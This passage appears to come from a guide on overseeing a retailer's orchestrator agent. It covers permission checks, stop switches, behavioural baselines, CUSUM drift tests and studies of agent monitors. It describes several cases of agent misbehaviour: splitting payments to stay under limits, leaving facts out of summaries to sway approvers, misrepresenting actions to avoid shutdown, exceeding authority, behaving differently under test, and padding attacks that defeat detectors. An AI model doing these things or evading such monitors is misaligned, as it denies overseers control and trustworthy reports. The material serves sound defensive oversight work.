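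An agent may have permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount, but an enforcement point that only checks access would let through a refund that still needs a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or one issued while the company has suspended refunds. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, June 2026) uses this example to introduce its framework, AgentBound. Kaul and Lan work at eBay.

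AgentBound consults three authorities before an agent acts. Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access and how much it may spend. A behavioural constitution contains the owner's signed rules on how the agent should act and when it should ask a person. A site action contract gives the receiving system's description of the action, including its risk and whether it can be reversed. Each authority returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, with any limits and obligations.

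The framework then applies the strictest verdict, which is max(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃) with the verdicts ordered permit < review < deny. All the limits and obligations apply together. For the coffee machine, the credential permits a refund of up to £180, while the managers' rules require a review above £100. The payment system's contract permits the payment but classes it as irreversible. The result is review, with an obligation to get the finance team's approval. If the credential had covered only £150, the result would have been deny, and the finance team's approval could not have changed it.

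Under this rule, adding an authority can only make the outcome stricter, which protects against one authority's rule being too lax but increases false alarms. If each of three authorities independently stopped 1% of acceptable actions, together they would stop 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 10,000 acceptable actions a day, that would be about 300 unnecessary reviews or refusals, compared with 100 for a single authority.

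For each decision, AgentBound produces a signed receipt that identifies the versions of the rules in force. The agent signs first, and the AgentBound service signs over the agent's signature. An outside auditor can fetch the same rules, repeat the evaluation and compare the results. A receipt would help settle a dispute about which returns policy applied on a given day, though it can't show that the policy was sensible.

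Kaul and colleagues define the AgentBound framework and design a benchmark for it, but they leave the empirical results to a future release, so AgentBound is still a proposal. The benchmark would measure, among other things, the share of rule-breaking actions that get through, and would test each authority's contribution by running the system without it. AgentBound assumes that nobody has compromised the evaluation engine or the signing keys. The three sets of rules may have different authors, but one engine evaluates them all, so a fault in the engine could defeat all three.

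### Setting expiry times

Short-lived permissions limit what a thief or a malfunctioning agent can do with them. The agencies recommend that organizations use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and remove any extra rights an agent received for a subtask as soon as the subtask ends. If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions used its own credential, about 70 would be valid at any moment if they lasted ten minutes, compared with 10,000 if they lasted a day.

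Some jobs recur for months without a person present, such as the nightly stock order. Kaul and colleagues handle these with two levels of permission. The owner signs a standing delegation that sets an expiry date and the maximum scope, but the agent can't act on it directly. Before each run, the system derives a short-lived task delegation from the standing one and attaches the owner's current rules. If the managers change the ordering rules on Monday afternoon, Monday night's order follows the new rules without anyone reauthorising the agent.

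A credential can expire before a person approves the request. The payment worker's credential lasts ten minutes, but the finance team may take an hour. Extending every credential to a day would solve this but leave thousands valid for that long. It's safer to store the request, issue a new credential after a person approves it, and run the checks again, much as Faramesh re-evaluates a deferred action.

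The orchestrator's powers should expire too. Its authority to issue credentials, for example, might last three months unless a manager renews it. Someone would then have to justify each power regularly, which would counter the gradual accumulation that turned a message router into an overseer. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures, and a renewal date is a good time to consider either.

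### The retailer's permission table

The table below shows one way to divide six powers. The operations manager owns the orchestrator, and other people hold the powers that would give the manager too much control.

| Power | Orchestrator | Judge | Enforcement point | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Chooses the worker and writes the instructions | Checks a copy | Blocks tasks outside the worker's role | Operations manager sets the goals |
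| Issuing credentials | Chooses the worker, order and amount | Checks a copy and can object | Creates the credential, for one order and ten minutes at most | Operations manager sets the limits |
| Refunds above £100 | Proposes | Gives the approver an opinion | Holds the payment until approval | Finance approver decides |
| Changing policy | No power | No power | Loads only signed versions | Operations manager proposes, head of finance signs |
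| Editing logs | No power | No power | Adds entries but can't alter them | Security manager decides on requests to delete old records |
| Stopping the orchestrator | No power | Can raise an alarm | Cuts off its credentials | Operations manager or on-call deputy decides |

The judge can object but can't carry out any of these actions. If it could approve large refunds or stop the orchestrator, it would be another overseeing agent and would need much the same controls. An objection sends the decision to a person, so the judge can cause a delay if it is wrong, but it can't move money.

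No one edits the log, though the retailer may need to delete old customer data. The agencies advise quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The security manager handles these requests because the operations manager might have reason to remove evidence of a mistake.

In this table, the enforcement point has a lot of power, and so does anyone who can change its rules, which makes changing policy the most sensitive row. A retailer with few managers could combine some of the roles, but it should keep the proposer and the signatory separate.

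### A named owner and control over changes

When several agents contribute to a decision, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for it. The agencies describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together wrongly approve a payment. Each agent has a limited job and the logs are fragmented, so the organisation struggles to identify which component caused the error or to assign responsibility. The agencies recommend that written policy define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

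As the orchestrator's owner, the retailer's operations manager accepts the risk of running it, keeps the list of its powers, decides whether to renew them and answers for its mistakes. The manager therefore needs the authority to restrict or stop it. Making a junior engineer responsible for an agent that only a director can switch off would give the company someone to blame without improving control. A named deputy has to cover nights and holidays, because the agents work around the clock.

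The owner must control more than permissions, because someone can also change the orchestrator's behaviour by editing its instructions, replacing its model, adding a tool or altering the reports it receives. Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to a lead agent could affect its subagents unpredictably, so the retailer should treat even a reworded instruction as a change that one person proposes and another signs. The software loads only the signed version. The agencies recommend integrity checks on task definitions, proof that agents are running unmodified code, and saved versions that operators can restore.

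The same process should cover the judge's criteria, and no one person should be able to change both those criteria and the orchestrator's instructions. Otherwise an engineer could tell the orchestrator to issue wider credentials and the judge to accept them. A supplier can also change the orchestrator by updating a hosted model, without any action by the retailer, so the retailer should fix the model version where the supplier allows it.

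Before adopting a new rule, the retailer can apply it to past decisions, which Fatmi calls replay. The software runs recorded actions through the new policy without executing them or rerunning the agents. Replaying a month of the retailer's actions, about 300,000 decisions, would take less than 40 minutes at the speed of Fatmi's prototype. If a new limit would have blocked 5,000 legitimate refunds, the managers would find out before it affected customers. Replay tests only the rules, so it can't show what the orchestrator would propose after a change to its instructions. To find that out, the retailer would have to compare the orchestrator's behaviour before and after the change.

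### Human approval, delay and fatigue

Suppose 200 refunds a day exceed £100 and the finance team spends three minutes approving each. That takes ten hours a day, more than one full-time approver can do. If lowering the limit to £50 tripled the number to 600, the team would need 30 hours a day, or about four people. Without weekend staff, a customer who asked on Friday evening would wait until Monday.

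A long queue can also make each approval less careful. If one in a hundred held refunds is wrong, someone reviewing 200 similar-looking refunds has to find two errors, and the quickest way to finish is to approve them all. Timothy B. Lee grew weary of his coding agent's requests, which suggests how this might happen, but his is one person's account. Neither Fatmi nor Kaul and colleagues measured how well people approve actions.

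The retailer could measure this by occasionally adding fake refund requests that break the policy and recording the approvers' miss rate, the share of these harmful requests they let through. If the rate rose on busy days, the retailer could hire another approver or reserve approval for the riskiest refunds. An approval screen that takes eight clicks would violate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of ease of use, which they included because people need to apply protection routinely and correctly.

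An agent can also stay under a fixed threshold by making several smaller payments. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a hypothetical company with a limit of $1,000 per transaction. Asked to pay $5,000, the agent makes five transfers of $1,000, each of which passes the check. One remedy is for the check to allow only one payment per invoice. The retailer's enforcement point already refuses a second refund on the same order, but it would allow five £90 refunds to one customer on five different orders. A running total for each customer would catch those.

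An approval can also go wrong when the approver has plenty of time. In another of Forrester's examples, an agent must get a procurement manager's approval for a vendor. It tells the manager that the vendor has the lowest price, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company. It leaves out pending litigation and a quality audit the vendor failed the previous quarter. The manager reasonably approves, and the log shows that a person made the decision.

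The example is hypothetical, but an agent could mislead people this way without setting out to deceive them. Any agent that summarises a case has to leave things out, and one that has already recommended an action may favour the facts that support it. The retailer's orchestrator might tell the finance team that the photograph shows a crack and that the customer reported it within 30 days, without mentioning that the customer has made claims for four cracked appliances that year.

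The retailer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software fill in the approval screen. The software would copy the order, price, delivery date, photograph and refund history directly from the company's records and show the orchestrator's summary separately. The judge could compare the summary with the records and point out omissions. A fixed set of fields will still miss facts nobody thought to include, such as a recall of that model of coffee machine, so the approver also needs access to the full record.

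The log should preserve what the approver saw as well as the decision. Koch and Wellbrock list the minimum evidence for any action that changes something outside the system:

- the identity and authority behind the action
- the policy applied and the resulting decision
- the state of the records beforehand
- the exact action and its details
- any approval or exception
- a reference to the result, such as a payment number
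- a link to the full trace

They describe an agent that pauses for approval of a purchase, as it should, but doesn't log who approved it or what the records showed at the time. Even if the purchase was acceptable, nobody could later prove it.

### Stopping the orchestrator

The stop mechanism must work without the orchestrator's cooperation. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. An orchestrator stuck in a loop may also never read a stop message. A shutdown request that the agent can decline, like the one between sessions in Anthropic's coding tool, lets it finish work tidily but is not an adequate emergency stop.

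The retailer should therefore put the switch in the system that creates credentials, and run that system under accounts that neither the orchestrator nor any worker can use. When the operations manager presses the switch, the system stops creating credentials for the orchestrator and its workers, cancels existing ones and ends the orchestrator's session. Without the cancellation, a worker could keep using a credential for up to ten minutes. The log and the orchestrator's saved memory remain so investigators can find out what went wrong. The retailer's plan for running without an overseer determines what the workers do in the meantime.

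The retailer lets either the operations manager or the on-call deputy stop the orchestrator alone, but requires both to agree before it restarts. If stopping it also took two people, a fault at night could continue while the manager tried to wake a colleague. A needless stop delays customers, but restarting a compromised orchestrator could repeat the original harm. For less serious problems, an alarm can trigger a narrower restriction, such as a temporary halt to new refund credentials.

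The retailer should rehearse a stop during a quiet hour and time it from the manager's decision to the last action by any agent. At an average of seven actions a minute, a 15-minute delay would allow about 100 more actions. It should also try to obtain a new credential through each type of worker during the rehearsal, because a forgotten key or an unlisted agent could let the orchestrator act after the switch appears to have worked.

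## Recording how an orchestrator normally behaves and detecting change

Most of the controls described so far check one decision or action at a time. An orchestrator can pass them all and still change for the worse. If it began sending fewer doubtful claims to people, each refund would still be within its limit, so the enforcement point would block nothing. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) treats this as the usual form of gradual drift in systems that delegate work. An agent's behaviour moves away from what its operators expected when they authorised it, even though every action is still permitted.

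A behavioural baseline is a record of how an agent behaves under known conditions, which a company can compare with the agent's later behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using baselines or rules to identify unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. Their guidance doesn't explain how to build a baseline for an orchestrator, but four steps follow fairly directly from its advice on testing and gradual deployment.

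### Building the baseline

The retailer first holds constant everything that shapes the orchestrator's behaviour, including the model version, the instructions, the tools, the list of workers, the policy versions and the contents of its memory. It numbers this combination, and the baseline applies only to that combination. If an engineer rewords an instruction halfway through the recording, the baseline will mix the behaviour of two different orchestrators.

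The second step is to build a set of test tasks with known right answers. The retailer might choose 300 ordinary cases copied from past orders and 200 rare or difficult ones. A difficult case could be a damage claim that contradicts the delivery record, or a worker's report containing an instruction to pay someone else. Each task needs several runs, because agents can act differently on identical prompts. If the orchestrator escalates a case (sends it to a person) in three runs out of five, that inconsistency is part of the baseline. The agencies also advise varying the test conditions, such as the timing and whether other agents are present.

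Next, the orchestrator receives real requests but can't act on them. The retailer's existing staff and software handle each request, while the log records what the orchestrator would have done, so customers aren't put at risk. This works best for the first decision on each request, because later decisions depend on reports from workers, and the workers never receive the orchestrator's instructions. The retailer can simulate those reports, but the results will then partly reflect the simulation.

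Finally, the orchestrator goes live on a small scale, perhaps handling 5% of requests with refunds capped at £20, while people check a sample of its decisions. At 500 decisions a day and a 2% escalation rate, a month of limited use would produce about 300 escalations, which is enough to reveal a large problem but not a subtle one.

A much shorter baseline would be nearly useless for rare events. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline. The retailer's orchestrator makes 20 decisions in about three minutes, and two out of three such samples would contain no escalations.

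### What to record

The retailer could record eight measures. A change in any of them has several possible explanations, some of them harmless.

| Measure | What the retailer records | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Tasks sent to each worker, and tasks per customer request | The orchestrator favours one worker, or splits jobs to stay under a limit |
| Permission grants | Number, scope and duration of credentials | It requests more access than the work needs |
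| Escalations | Decisions it sends to a person | It has become less cautious, or the cases have become easier |
| Blocks | Requests the enforcement point refuses | It misreads a rule, or an attacker is looking for gaps |
| Overrides | Decisions that people reverse | Its decisions are worse, or the approvers are more careful |
| Tool sequences | The order in which agents call tools | It has found a shortcut, or someone has hijacked an agent |
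| Delay | Time from request to decision | It is stuck in loops, or the supplier has changed the model |
| Disagreement with the judge | Tasks and credentials to which the judge objects | The orchestrator or the judge has changed |

Other sources propose similar measures. *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, a wiki page based on Gartner's advice, suggests tracking how often an overseer intervenes, how often it wrongly blocks an action, how long overseers take and how often they disagree. Rath proposes twelve measures, including changes in tool sequences, the number of messages needed to hand over a task, and how often people intervene.

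Rath combines the twelve measures into a single index from 0 to 1, and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive periods. A single number is convenient but can hide a serious change. Human intervention accounts for a fifteenth of the index, so if that component fell from perfect stability to zero, an index of 0.94 would fall only to about 0.87. The retailer would do better to watch each measure separately.

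The orchestrator's own log deserves the most attention because it contains every request the orchestrator sent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an orchestrator can split a harmful job among several subagents so that none of their individual logs reveals it.

A company can also miss small changes when it monitors each worker separately. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups, each with its own monitoring team and baseline, where nobody could see a pattern across all three. At the retailer, each worker's tasks lead to an average of five escalations a day. Nobody would notice a fall to 4.75 for any one worker, but across all 40 it would mean ten fewer escalations a day.

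The record has to come from outside the orchestrator, because an agent that has crashed or that an attacker controls can't be relied on to report its own failure (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026). *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, their draft standard for reporting agents' status, has agents send regular signals to a server, which marks an agent unreachable when the signals stop. Supervisors and operators can also report on an agent, and some of their reports override the agent's own. The server keeps a history that nobody can rewrite. The draft covers an agent's status but not the content of its messages, so the retailer would still need its own decision log.

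### Test results, live records and written rules

The test tasks produce a test baseline, and live use produces a live baseline. A written specification is meant to establish how the orchestrator should behave, which neither baseline does.

A test baseline allows a fair comparison between two versions of an orchestrator because both face the same cases. However, it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A live baseline includes whatever customers send, but it changes with the seasons and the product range. In January, for example, the retailer handles more returns and fewer stock orders.

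Suppose the specification requires the orchestrator to escalate every claim that a product injured someone, but the live baseline shows that it escalates only 80% of them. A test for change would accept 80% as normal and raise an alarm only if the figure moved. The retailer can find the fault only by comparing the baseline with the specification, which it should do before approving any baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar comparison during operation, with software checking an agent's current objectives against an approved specification before the agent acts.

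### A control band and a cumulative sum

Suppose the retailer has approved its baseline and the orchestrator escalates 2% of its decisions. At 10,000 decisions a day, it escalates an average of 200. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation, or usual day-to-day spread, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A control band of three standard deviations on either side of the average runs from 158 to 242. Chance alone would take the count outside the band about once a year.

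Suppose the rate falls to 1.9%, or 190 escalations a day. Ten more decisions a day, or about 3,650 a year, now go ahead without a person seeing them. The new average is well inside the band, so the daily count would fall below 158 only about once every four months, and the retailer might dismiss that as a quiet day.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, detects small changes sooner by adding them up. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. To detect a fall, the retailer calculates a running sum each day:

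*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (200 − *X*ₜ)/14 − 0.357)

*X*ₜ is the number of escalations on day *t*. The fraction measures how far the count fell below average, in standard deviations. The allowance, 0.357, stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. It is usually set to half the change the company wants to detect, which here is a fall of ten escalations, or 10/14 = 0.714 standard deviations. The sum never goes below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, here 5.

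The same test is simpler in whole escalations, where the allowance is 5 and the threshold is 70. Each day the retailer subtracts the day's count from 195 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. If the first three days have 190, 183 and 201 escalations, the total goes to 5, then 17, then 11. While the orchestrator behaves normally, the total tends to fall by five a day, so it stays near zero. After the rate drops to 1.9%, the total tends to rise by five a day and reaches 70 in about two weeks.

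Two averages describe how well such a test works. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to false statements in generated text, defines them as the average run length to a false alarm and the expected detection delay. Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula, estimates both:

average number of days to an alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average daily change in the sum before the floor at zero applies, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166, or 6.166. The formula gives 299 days when nothing has changed (Δ = −0.357) and 13.4 days after the fall to 1.9% (Δ = +0.357). On average, the retailer would detect the fall in about 13 days, after roughly 130 decisions had gone ahead without a person, and would have one false alarm about every 300 days.

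A lower threshold gives faster detection and more false alarms. With a threshold of 4, the delay would be about 11 days and there would be a false alarm about every 140 days. To detect a rise as well as a fall, the retailer would need a second sum, which would double the false alarms. The retailer should also keep the control band, which would usually detect a sudden drop to 150 escalations on the day it happened.

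### What these figures assume

The calculation assumes that decisions are independent, and at a retailer they often aren't. One faulty batch of coffee machines could produce 60 similar claims in a week, and the orchestrator might escalate all of them. If clusters like this raised the true standard deviation from 14 to 20, the same test would give a false alarm about every eight weeks instead of every 300 days. The retailer should measure the daily variation from its own records rather than rely on the formula.

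An orchestrator with memory may also base today's decisions on yesterday's. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors should look for a change in how each interaction depends on earlier ones, which is harder to model than a change in an average. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) offers a test that controls false alarms without requiring decisions to be independent. The test instead requires the probability of a bad event on each task to stay at or below a fixed ceiling, whatever happened on earlier tasks. This test might suit overrides better than escalations, because the retailer can set the ceiling at the highest probability it would accept.

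The calculation also assumes a stable mix of tasks. Suppose refund decisions make up 25% of the total and the orchestrator escalates 5% of them, compared with 1% of everything else. The overall rate is 2%. If refunds fell to 22.5% of decisions, the overall rate would fall to 1.9% even though the orchestrator had not changed, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm in about 13 days. Separate tests for each type of task avoid this but produce more false alarms in total.

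The baseline average is an estimate. After a week at full volume, its standard error (its typical error) is about five escalations a day, as large as the test's whole allowance. An average set five too high would cause a false alarm about every 38 days. After 90 days, the standard error falls to about 1.5. The control band therefore works for a new orchestrator almost immediately, but a CUSUM this sensitive needs about three months of records.

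The retailer could set its alarm thresholds the way *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. The study runs five change detectors, including CUSUM, on conversations with a language model, and chooses each threshold using only conversations in which nothing changed. This keeps the thresholds from being tuned to the changes the detectors are supposed to find. The study counts an alarm as an early warning only if, among other conditions, it comes before the alarm for falling accuracy in the same conversation. By that standard, an escalation alarm at the retailer would be early only if it came before people began reversing more of the orchestrator's decisions.

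### Experiments on detecting abnormal behaviour

Most of the experiments below, published in 2025 and 2026, tested whether a monitor could recognise a single abnormal run. None measured whether a working orchestrator's decisions to delegate, grant access or escalate had drifted over weeks or months. The experiments do show how often monitors built on normal behaviour miss problems or raise false alarms.

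*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) comes closest to the method described here. It covers 2,823 agent runs with four models, and Dubey deliberately introduced failures into many of the runs. The main monitor learned only from healthy runs. At each step it predicts what the agent will do next, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adds up the errors with a CUSUM (cumulative sum). Dubey set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs in a separate sample would exceed it.

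The monitor's detection rate varied widely with the type of failure. Across nine collections of runs, it caught 48 to 100% of loops, in which an agent repeats itself. It caught 66 to 86% of cases of goal drift in four of the five collections that had any, but at most 20% of cases in which an agent had received the wrong document. In another comparison, the monitor detected 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. Ordinary software that recomputed the agent's totals from the tool results caught 60% of the failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The deliberate failures may have been easier to detect than natural ones, since the monitor caught only one of three natural fabrications. The work is a preprint by a single author.

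In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that in eleven earlier evaluations of such monitors, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than a company is likely to see. Abbasi and colleagues then tested several of their own detectors and AlignmentCheck, a published monitor in which a language model judges whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. The table shows the expected results if attackers hijacked 2% of runs. AgentDrift is a set of synthetic runs, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs by real models.

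| Detector | Test data | Hijacked runs caught | Other runs wrongly flagged | Alerts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tool use and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
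| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |

Suppose the retailer's 10,000 daily decisions come from 2,500 customer requests, and each request counts as one run. The trained detector in the first row would raise about 510 alerts a day, of which 39 would be correct. If attackers hijacked only one run in a thousand, about one alert in 250 would be correct. Most alerts are false because normal runs are so much more common than hijacked ones, not because the detector is especially bad at telling them apart.

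The trained detectors also worked only on the kind of data they had learned from. None of those trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. Some were also easy for an attacker to defeat. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text containing the attacker's instruction, the detector in the first row caught 3% of hijacked runs, down from 77%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent.

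Language models without special training seem weak at detecting abnormal agent behavior. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to distinguish abnormal runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for the purpose did better. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested detectors of harmful changes caused by false entries in an agent's memory. On one benchmark, such changes made up about 4% of one agent's cases. There, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, achieved an average precision of 0.13, about three times what random guessing would give. *DriftGuard*'s own trained detector scored higher on every benchmark.

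Some methods look for anomalies across whole systems of agents. *LumiMAS* (2025) added a second stage that classified each suspected anomaly, which reduced the false positive rate by about 60% on average. But the classifier tended to mislabel deliberate manipulation as ordinary hallucination. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents agents' interactions as a graph and looks for unusual agents, messages and sequences. Abbasi and colleagues list its evaluation as qualitative, with no detection rates.

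Rath's study is the only one here about gradual change in systems with a router agent, which is a kind of orchestrator. Rath simulated 847 workflows, and task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems. Because the workflows were simulated, these results reflect Rath's assumptions about how agents drift and are not evidence that real agents drift this way.

These monitors and the retailer's CUSUM address different problems. A daily count can reveal a small change spread over thousands of decisions, but not which decisions were wrong. It would also miss a single disastrous decision, because a fraudulent £50,000 stock order adds only one to the day's total. The retailer still needs fixed limits and checks on individual actions.

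### When the normal behaviour is already bad

A baseline records what an agent does, including anything it does wrong. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. The paper uses "drift" to mean overreach within one task, not change over time. In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it was given is enough, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

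The benchmark tested thirteen models on 648 tasks, each with an adequate permitted method and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Among the six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 43 to 61% of runs. The rates hardly changed between repeated runs, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model. A company that recorded such an agent would get a stable baseline that included the unauthorised behaviour, so a test for change would not flag it.

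Overreach was usually avoidable, since at least one run completed the task without it in 86% of the tasks analysed. But a low rate of overreach wasn't necessarily a good sign, because the model with the lowest rate, 3%, completed only 27% of its tasks. If the retailer recorded only violations, it might prefer an orchestrator that had few of them because it did little work.

Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so the figures don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted method feasible in only 70% of them. The benchmark also leaves out delegation between agents, so an orchestrator's rate could be higher or lower. The study is still good evidence that an agent can behave consistently without behaving acceptably, and that the retailer needs its written specification as well as a baseline.

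### Slow change and model updates

Many companies keep a baseline current by recalculating it from recent data, but this can hide the change the baseline was meant to reveal. Suppose the orchestrator's daily escalations fall by one each week, and the retailer compares each day with the average of the previous 30. That average stays about two escalations above the current level, less than the test's allowance of five. The CUSUM would still raise an alarm about every 100 days, but each time the recent figures would look nearly normal. After a year, escalations would have fallen from 200 a day to 148. A test against the original average would raise an alarm within about two months.

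Automatic thresholds carry a similar risk. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM whose threshold adjusts to keep false alarms at a chosen rate. The adjustment doesn't distinguish false alarms from correct ones, so during a long, slow change it might raise the threshold until the change no longer triggers an alarm.

Changing an agent's underlying model can invalidate its baseline. Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents using Qwen 2.5, then applied it to agents using Llama 3.1 with the same tools and matching tasks. Its score for ranking failed runs above healthy ones fell to 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on Llama 3.1 raised the score to 0.885.

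New tools can have the same effect. As Abbasi and colleagues hid more of the tool names from one detector, the share of acceptable runs it wrongly flagged rose from 19% to 66%. If the retailer gave its orchestrator a new delivery-tracking tool, a monitor trained on the old tools might treat ordinary use of the new one as suspicious.

### Acting differently under test

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation in ways that improve their results. They don't estimate how often this happens. If the retailer's orchestrator did this, the test baseline would record how it behaves when it detects a test, and a clean test result after an update would offer little reassurance about live use.

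To check whether the orchestrator behaves differently in tests, the retailer can take a few hundred real decisions from the previous week and present the same cases again in the test environment, with the same records and memory. This is better than comparing ordinary test results with live records, because test cases may be harder. The orchestrator won't make exactly the same decisions each time, so the retailer also needs to measure how much they vary between two runs in the test environment. If live and test decisions differ much more than the two test runs do, something about the test is affecting the decisions. The cause might be as ordinary as a tool that responds faster in testing, so the retailer would have to look at the cases that differed.

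The retailer can also make tests harder to recognise by giving the test environment realistic order numbers and working tools, and by not mentioning a test in its instructions. It can also plant invented requests among live ones, with the enforcement point set to hold any payment they produce. A capable model may still notice, so the test baseline is better for comparing versions than for proving that one is safe, and the limits at the enforcement point have to hold however the orchestrator behaved under test.

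### Renewing a baseline

A baseline needs renewal when the orchestrator changes or the business does. Renewal is also an opportunity for bad behaviour to become the new normal, so the retailer follows these rules:

- Any change to the model, instructions, tools, workers or policies ends the current baseline. The new version runs the full set of test tasks before it goes live.
- The old and new versions handle the same real requests for a week, with only the old version able to act. Someone reads a sample of the decisions on which they differ.
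- Nobody renews a baseline while an alarm remains unexplained, and days affected by a known incident stay out of the data.
- The retailer compares each new baseline with the written specification and with the first approved baseline, as well as with the most recent one.
- The engineer who proposed the change can't approve the new baseline.

Comparing each new baseline with the first one matters because a series of small renewals can hide gradual change, as a moving average can. If each of five updates reduced escalations by 3%, every step might look acceptable, but the total reduction would be about 14%. The retailer could require the head of finance to approve any baseline that differs from the first by more than 10%.

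After an update, the retailer can't use the sensitive CUSUM until it has enough new records. Until then, people should check more decisions by hand, and the orchestrator should start with tighter limits. The retailer also keeps the previous version ready in case the new one performs badly. If a supplier updates a hosted model without notice, the retailer may be unable to take any of these steps. Running perhaps 50 test tasks each day would help the retailer detect such an update if it changes behaviour noticeably.

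The test tasks also need to be updated, because tasks that have become public might appear in a model's later training data, and new products bring new kinds of claim. Replacing a fifth of the tasks each quarter would keep the set current while leaving most of it available for comparison.

### Responding to an alarm

A statistical alarm means only that a measure has changed. With eight measures, each tested in one direction and giving a false alarm every 300 days, the retailer would have a false alarm about every five weeks. Suspending the orchestrator each time could harm customers more than drift would. The response should therefore start small and become stricter as evidence of harm grows.

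*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists a similar range of responses to a suspect agent: reducing its permissions, asking for human review, sending its work elsewhere and isolating the agent. In that design, the orchestrator responds when a worker looks suspect, but if the orchestrator is the suspect, the response has to come from people and from software it can't control. The retailer has three levels of response.

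| Response | When it applies | What happens | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | One measure raises an alarm and nobody has found harm | The orchestrator keeps working while people investigate | Operations manager |
| Reduced permissions | The review finds no explanation within two working days, or the orchestrator has requested unusually wide access | People approve refunds above £50, and the orchestrator can't issue credentials for customers' addresses | Operations manager and head of finance |
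| Suspension | Someone confirms a harmful action, or there are signs that an attacker controls the orchestrator | The operations manager or deputy uses the stop switch outside the orchestrator's control | Operations manager and deputy together |

After an alarm, the operations manager first checks whether the log is complete, whether anyone changed the configuration and whether the mix of tasks has shifted. If none of these explains the alarm, people have to look at decisions. They are more likely to find the missing escalations by giving recent cases to the saved earlier version of the orchestrator and reading the ones it would have escalated than by reading a random sample. If escalations fall from 200 to 190 a day, only about ten of the 9,810 decisions that nobody escalated should have gone to a person, and a random sample of 200 would include any of them only about a fifth of the time.

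Reducing permissions gives the retailer more time, but the lower approval limit would triple the finance team's queue, so the retailer could keep it in place for only a few days. The retailer could instead restrict only the type of task that caused the alarm.

Some restrictions should take effect before anyone investigates. The agencies recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. These rules are most useful when waiting could cause irreversible harm. If the orchestrator suddenly requests credentials for thousands of customers' addresses, the enforcement point should refuse the request at once and alert the on-call deputy. Gosmar and colleagues' draft lists "under review" and "quarantine" as possible agent states, so that other agents and operators can see a restriction and send work elsewhere.

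After the retailer finds and fixes the cause, it restores permissions in stages, watches the measure that triggered the alarm, and adds the case to the test tasks. If the alarm turns out to be false, the manager records the reason but doesn't change the threshold, because raising it after each false alarm would eventually make it too high to trigger any alarm.

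## Setting up a separate model to judge the orchestrator

The retailer relies on its judge to find individual decisions that stay within every limit but are still wrong. To set it up, the retailer has to choose which decisions the judge assesses, when, on what evidence, by what criteria and with what consequences.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described judges that check their own agents. These judges mostly assess coding and browsing actions, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how well a judge would assess an orchestrator.

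### Which decisions to judge

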